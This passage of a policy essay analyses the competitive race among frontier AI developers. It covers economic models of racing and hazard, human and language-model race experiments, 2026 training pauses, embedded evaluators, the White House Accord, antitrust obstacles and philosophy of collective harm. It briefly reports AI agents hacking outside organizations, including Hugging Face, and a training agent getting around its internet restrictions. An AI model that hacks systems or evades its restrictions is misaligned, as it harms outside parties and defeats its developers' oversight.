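Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two forces in the speed example: a developer's disregard for harm to others and its hope of taking business from rivals. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each devote a fixed share of their computing power to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all three stand to earn. Safety knowledge grows each month, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches each new level of capability.

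The model measures danger as hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Racing developers settle at the speed where

V = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

V is how much total hazard falls if every developer takes a month longer. N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later earnings, κ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn.

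A developer that arrives a month earlier gains r by getting its money sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N through better odds of winning. Because it speeds up alone, it adds only V/N to the total hazard. Setting the gain equal to the added hazard and multiplying by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Under a common rule, which sets one speed for everyone to maximize the developers' joint earnings, the condition is V = r, because speeding up together adds the full V to the hazard and improves nobody's odds of winning.

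In the main calibration, N is 3, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Racing developers stop accelerating where V is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the level at which they would stop under a common rule. The table gives the resulting speeds and risks.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
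|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

How much of the risk comes from rivalry for the prize depends on whether one first removes the rivalry or developers' neglect of part of the hazard they create. Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule removes, so by this measure rivalry would account for nearly all of the problem. If each developer instead counts all the hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and rivalry accounts for only 39% of the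 69 points. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much relative weight.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The calibration also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ high enough to produce that result. The model can therefore show how strong competition would have to be for developers to race this hard, and how much slower they would go under a common rule, but it cannot show that they are racing this hard.

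The case for a common rule still holds if the estimated danger is lower, though the numbers are smaller. If full speed carries a 25% risk, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Rivalry accounts for 44% of that difference, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the period would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed level of racing an equilibrium. Developers might still race in those cases, but at a different speed.

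The common rule also doesn't set the best speed for society, because it is based on the developers' earnings and leaves out both the harm to everyone else and the benefits to customers. The remaining 6% risk is the amount the developers would accept for themselves.

Extra safety work reduces risk less when developers also speed up their research. If all three developers raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, whereas the same safety share under a common rule would bring it to about 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow development. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

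Complete openness could slow the race without a speed limit. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each one's research would speed up all of them equally. In the model, developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, delaying publication by even a few months would restore some of the advantage, companies would keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could read the rest.

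### More developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors through different reasoning. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

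The three economists' central condition is whether a company's expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive or negative. It is positive when there are few companies and negative above a critical number, but companies keep racing even above that number. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that companies would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

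Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it safely, and that there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 30. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, and the expected value of losing to a rival is −12. Each company would rather that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, each prefers to build it itself. This resembles Tan's "suicide region", and the number of competitors determines whether companies enter it.

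The critical number of companies also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, they can also reduce the danger, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number, more resources increase the danger. A policy that restricts every company's resources could therefore make the race more dangerous in an industry with few companies.

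The fixed pool is the most important assumption here. New AI companies often raise new money and buy new chips, so a rival may add to the industry's resources instead of dividing them. In Gan's model, each extra developer brings its own computing power, and a fourth developer still makes the other three race harder. But that result assumes the number of developers doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each one adds its own danger, the pressure from the prize peaks at three developers, and beyond that each may slow down a little. The total risk still rises with each added developer up to five, the largest number in the calculations. The models therefore give more consistent results for the overall danger than for how any one company would behave.

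They also differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slower leads competitors to slow too and can leave all of them better off. In Gan's calibration, if one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that binding all three would achieve. But if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the developers' business, a slight slowdown by one would lead the others to speed up.

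### When danger itself slows a race

In all of these models, developers choose their speed once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any time. Racing is the only possible equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and pacing is the only one when it is above (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs, either can be an equilibrium.

Here α is the rate at which a company's profit grows when it advances at top speed, β is the rate at which that profit shrinks when a rival advances at top speed, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If α is 0.6 per year, β is 0.2 per year and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.3 per year. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, these cutoffs correspond to an 18% and a 26% chance of disaster per year.

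The lower cutoff exists because a company that races alone earns at least as much as it would if both raced, and faces the same danger. If mutual racing pays better than pacing, no promise or threat can get the two companies to pace. The upper cutoff is higher because the rival's behavior matters. Between the cutoffs, both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, and a company that cares only about profit won't accept even that small loss.

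The range in which companies can get stuck this way is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the damage that one company's progress does to the other's profits. Faster safety research narrows the range and lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to three quarters in the example, the cutoffs fall to about 10% and 14% a year. Patient companies also have more reason to pace themselves if the hazard grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of a race.

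Information has the opposite effect here from its effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only if companies reveal new capabilities quickly enough, because it depends on the threat that both will race forever once one is caught cheating. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay in revealing them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can use the knowledge to compete but not to enforce restraint. Publishing test results is therefore more likely to help if rivals can respond to what they learn and would prefer to slow down together.

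Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. This makes waiting valuable, because safety knowledge can catch up while a company pauses. A pause would bring less benefit if researchers learn about safety mainly by studying the newest models, since it would slow their work too. The benefit might be greater if companies could move computing power from capability to safety.

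### People playing the race

The models assume that developers calculate their best choices correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other, and both chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The round payoffs were:

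| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player with more progress won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Only the winner or tied players then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

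Two players who are always safe can each expect 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 18 and 50, or 68, but only if they avoid the setback. Their expected payoff is therefore 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk, so the safe pair does better when p is above 9/68, or about 13%. Mutual safety was worse than mutual unsafe play in the 10% group, where unsafe players could expect about 61 each, and much better in the other groups.

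Even at 90%, however, players are strongly tempted to be unsafe once. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. It carries a setback risk of only 10% and has an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. A rival who copies the other player's last move would catch up a round later, so being unsafe once works best in the final round, but neither player knows which round that is.

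The results did not support either of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict players' choices. The researchers then added the group facing a maximum risk of 10%, whose behavior differed by about a third of a standard deviation. In the regressions, this group appears to have played unsafe more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

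The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one, which roughly doubled the odds. Falling behind also predicted unsafe choices, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. After rounds in which the player had been unsafe, the estimated effect of falling behind was slightly negative. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn that they don't establish cause and effect.

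The finding about opponents' choices is more robust and bears more directly on the race. If people respond to recklessness in kind, one unsafe developer can lead others to act unsafely even if they don't enjoy taking risks. The same habit could help sustain restraint, because players were also more likely to choose safely after their opponent had done so.

### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five players. Over the first five rounds of the two-player version, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The seven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves did not match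 the human pattern. A clustering algorithm found 11 common types of sequence. About 13% of the sequences, including roughly half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fit none of these types. Human players produced all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fit just two.

Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as players were added, unlike in most of the formal models. The effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt gave its company an executive with a large appetite for risk, it was unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

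A language model can also make a plausible move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could reconstruct the current state of a race only 37% of the time, and it calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17% of cases. When the prompt spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, though the rules had not changed.

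These results are weak evidence of what AI companies will do. They are more useful as a warning against using language models in place of people in studies of the race, since the choice of model and the wording of the prompt can change the outcome.

### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

In both experiments, a setback ruins only the player who suffers it, whereas the catastrophe that AI developers fear would also hit careful rivals and people who never took part. If either player's setback wiped out both payoffs, two unsafe players would keep theirs only if both avoided a setback. Two safe players would then do better than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk passed about 7%, instead of 13%. This would make restraint by both players more valuable, but restraint by only one would be worth less because the other's setback could still ruin them.

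Nobody outside the games could be hurt, so the experiments cannot show whether players would slow down to protect the public. The players also could not make agreements, and they had no customers, employees or regulators to answer to. Human participants risked their earnings from a short online task. A developer's leaders could lose their company or their lives, which might make them more careful, but they could also win a fortune. The experiments do not show which would influence them more.

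## Stopping alone and voluntary agreements between companies

Unlike the people who played these online races, AI companies can make agreements with each other, and any of them can also slow down without one. The second and third premises of the argument for a duty to call for government intervention are that no developer can end the race alone and that voluntary agreements between developers will not hold.

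### What one company can achieve

Unilateral restraint means one developer slows or stops with no assurance that the others will. How much this delays the most capable AI depends on the developer's lead. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability in January and the runner-up in April. If the leader stops for six weeks, that capability arrives six weeks later. If it stops for six months, the runner-up still gets there in April, so the delay is only three months. A stop by the runner-up causes no delay, because the leader still gets there in January. The leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so none of them can cause a delay of much more than a few months by stopping alone, even if its rivals don't speed up.

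That time could still be useful. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian news report, Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A company that stops also prevents its own accidents during the pause, whether or not it is in the lead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from one developer, which could have run its tests more safely without anyone's cooperation. Rivals may slow down too, as they do in Gan's main calibration. A company that gives up revenue also makes its warnings more believable to lawmakers and to rivals who suspect the warnings are marketing.

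Several things can offset these gains. Customers may move to the company with the best model, and their money then helps fund its next training run. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may follow. Anthropic told prospective investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of the company. A company that falls behind may also lose influence over its rivals and lawmakers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin attributes the remark "you can't do safety from second place" to Anthropic.

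Staff can also leave because a company is moving too fast. Joe Benton quit an Anthropic safety team to hold AI companies to account. According to Știrile ProTV, he wrote that many safety researchers believe their employers must either stop and let less conscientious companies replace them, or continue and risk helping to cause enormous harm.

### The pauses of 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not keep its models safe as they became more capable. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at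 a valuation of $380 billion the same month, but does not claim that the valuation caused the change. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without a lead could still prevent its own accidents by stopping, though it would gain the world little time.

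After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed its broader development work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned training run to August 28, six days before the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Each company cited safety failures, so the two pauses do not show that one led to the other.

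OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The effect on OpenAI's revenue is unclear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9. These releases show that customers had alternatives to OpenAI, but not that Anthropic sped up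 to exploit OpenAI's absence, since companies prepare models for months.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and he said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay and said it was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. OpenAI also published its call to keep building smarter AI, within shared limits, on November 30.

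Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost progress would equal about 12 weeks at the old speed. But Anthropic postponed only pretraining, and could keep improving and selling its existing models. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day. Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. The blog adds that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and that no outsider saw the original schedule.

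Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The rule should delay progress by less than two weeks per model, because researchers can continue using the previous model while they wait.

None of these measures ended the race, which supports the second premise, but all were too short to show what would happen if a leading developer stopped for a year. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, the longest it has held back a finished model. Amodei said the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. With leads this short, a developer that stops for long will probably lose first place without delaying the frontier much.

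But a company that cannot stop the race can still reduce the risk, and the 2026 cases suggest that a company can pause briefly without serious harm to its business. OpenAI launched its flagship within days of restarting its largest run. In October, Anthropic told investors about its delay, and in November it still raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The second premise is therefore a poor excuse for refusing to pause for a few weeks to fix a known danger.

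### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a careful company can also make its rivals more careful, which he calls the "race to the top". He bases much of his case on recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can put similar pressure on rivals, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei says the effect is strongest when Anthropic is ahead but also works to some extent when it is behind.

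Mowshowitz's objection starts from Amodei's concession that leading accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages rivals to do both. The extra speed might be justified if Anthropic's safety practices were sufficient, but he thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company has less reason to insist on being first if it can influence others from second place. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

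The evidence is mixed. Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators by promising to do the same, the kind of imitation Amodei predicts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange in which Amodei lists costly choices, including holding back Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's opposing list includes $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate Anthropic's own research. Neither list is conclusive, because the net effect depends on how fast and how carefully the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

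A company may lose recruits if it refuses to adopt a popular safety practice, so it has a reason to copy rivals that adopt one. If it refuses to copy a rival's slowdown, it may also lose some recruits, but it gains time on that rival. The race to the top is therefore more likely to spread testing and disclosure than to get companies to slow down.

### When rivals can cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), treat the neglect of safety under competition as a collective action problem like the bakeries', in a passage that Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes. They identify five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is about beliefs, and the others correspond to the four payoffs in a two-player game:

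- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more, which raises R.
- Low exposure: a company loses less by cooperating while others defect, which raises S.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by defecting while others cooperate, which lowers T.
- Shared downside: mutual defection is worse for everyone, which lowers P.

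In the earlier example of an assurance game, T, R, P and S were 4, 5, −4 and −6, and a developer needed to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back. If lower exposure raises S to −5, that threshold falls to one-half. If T also falls to 3, the threshold falls to one-third. Cooperation can therefore become much easier without any penalty for defectors.

In 2026 some of these conditions favored cooperation and others did not. The developers had reason to see a shared downside. KTVU reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September that its AI had hacked outside organizations. But short leads meant high exposure, and recursive self-improvement threatened to increase the advantage of defecting, because a small lead could grow. The remaining condition is trust, which companies can try to build by letting outsiders check what they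 are doing.

### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuous, employee-level access, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Anthropic has since given six people from METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

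Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months inside the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavorable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees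 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the program and praises the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

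Both companies have therefore kept part of their promise, Anthropic more fully than OpenAI. Even partial access allowed METR to estimate, from internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast. Evaluators who can measure one developer's pace could help verify an agreement about pace. They could also check claims that outsiders currently can't, such as Anthropic's claim of a six-week delay, if their access covered training schedules. However, the companies choose their own evaluators, who can publish a warning if they find a problem but can't halt a training run.

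### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more developers. President Trump and six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

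The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

- Technical controls monitor what models can do, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

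The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged that turning the measures into law might make sense later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could follow it to very different standards.

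OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. This is weak evidence that the accord changed the company's behavior, because Altman had made a stronger promise 17 days before the signing. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so full compliance would make the race safer in some ways without slowing it.

### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Unlike internal safety controls, an agreement between developers on how fast to proceed would face an obstacle in US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits but treat some kinds as illegal outright, including direct limits on price or output. Felstead warns that an agreed pause could count as a restriction on output. A company that decides by itself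 to pause probably runs no such risk, but pausing alone leaves it most exposed to its rivals.

Good intentions may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because it would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that Congress had already chosen to protect competition. AI developers could argue that their case is different because a short, narrow pause makes a product safer without suppressing competition, but no court has settled that question. Existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

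In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it among themselves. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The allegation does not prove that any agreement exists, but it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing one.

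*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request for a government waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Both may be right, because sharing test methods or incident reports is legally much safer than agreeing to delay a model. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

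A waiver would make an agreement on pace legal, but it would not force companies to comply. A company could still refuse to join, train in secret or withdraw when a rival threatened to overtake it. Anthropic's February change shows that even a safety-minded developer may drop a promise it considers too burdensome. That promise was unilateral, though, and an agreement that also bound its rivals might have lasted longer.

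The third premise is therefore less certain than the second. Developers have not publicly made an agreement on pace, so there is no known case of one failing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, selfish companies can sustain one if the danger to their own profits is high enough and they can detect cheating quickly. A more defensible premise is that developers cannot count on a voluntary agreement. They would need legal permission, evaluators with much more access, and the participation of every company close enough to take the lead, and by the end of November 2026 they had none of these in full.

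Antitrust law has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition between them, since the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. Developers that avoid agreeing to slow down for fear of antitrust law can therefore still ask the government, jointly and in public, to limit how fast they develop AI.

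## Shared responsibility for a risk that no single company controls

A developer that cannot end the race by stopping may say it is not responsible for the race, because rivals would build the same technology anyway. Politicians have long defended arms exports this way. In 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that closing the country's defense industry would mean "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply", according to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, replies that this defense is often factually wrong, because many sales leave the victims of oppressive regimes worse off than they would otherwise be. It is harder to say what is wrong with the defense when the facts support it.

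### "If we don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover argues that if this excuse is good, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not cover, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer.

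A different excuse is that one's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. When they return a week later, they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 plates instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the first time. Glover concludes that if 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

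The principle does not refute the weapons scientist's argument, because his replacement would do the same harm. Glover therefore turns to side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, which his replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle may also make the work less respectable among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can be self-reinforcing, as when each person who abandons a currency gives others a reason to abandon it. But Glover admits that they will sometimes be too weak, for example if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can find no other job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the paper, explains that Glover accepts the consequentialist verdict that an act in such cases is not wrong if it genuinely makes no difference.

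The excuse that a rival would do the same work anyway is weaker when every rival uses it too. Five developers may all race while each correctly says that the race would go on without it. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does, that person has no reason to cooperate alone, and the fault lies with the others. AI developers are rarely in that position, because their rivals' plans depend partly on theirs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared standards so that progress does not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". Each developer that hurries therefore makes it harder for the rest to be cautious.

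### Whether a difference that nobody notices can be wrong

Glover's bandits take something their victims could count. Derek Parfit devised a harder case, the harmless torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version Nefsky uses in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a thousand people each turn up the dial on an electric shock machine by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any two neighboring settings, but is in agony at the last one. Each torturer can say that the victim would have been in as much pain without that one turn.

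Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should belong to the harmful set. Parfit tried to specify whose acts belong to the set, but later conceded that his rules left out the people he wanted to include.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues instead that each such act might make a difference. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th leads the butcher to order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing farmers to raise and kill 25 more. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale. Kagan calls this a triggering case and argues that the torturers' case is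 another. If the first setting is painless and the last is agony, some notch must change how the victim feels, and each torturer might be the one who turns it.

Nefsky rejects that last step, because the boundary between more and less pain may be vague. A man can go bald one hair at a time even though no single lost hair makes him bald. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with her and calls Kagan's approach untenable. Chappell sides with Kagan in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), arguing that people misdescribe these cases. He thinks that either many of the acts make very small differences or a few make large ones.

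Whoever is right about the torturers, AI developers are more like the butcher's customers, because each contributes a chance of causing a catastrophe that everyone would notice. Budolfson (2018) raises a more relevant objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejecting the appeal to expected consequences. Chappell explains in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that the objection relies on buffers. A shopper who knows how much slack the supply chain has may be confident that one purchase is nowhere near triggering a new order, so the average effect of a purchase overstates the expected effect of that one.

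In AI, defenses strong enough to contain any accident would be a buffer. Rivals' recklessness would also be one, but only if it made a catastrophe almost certain. If rivals have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, one more developer with an independent 1% chance still raises the total to 90.1%.

### Adding to the expected harm

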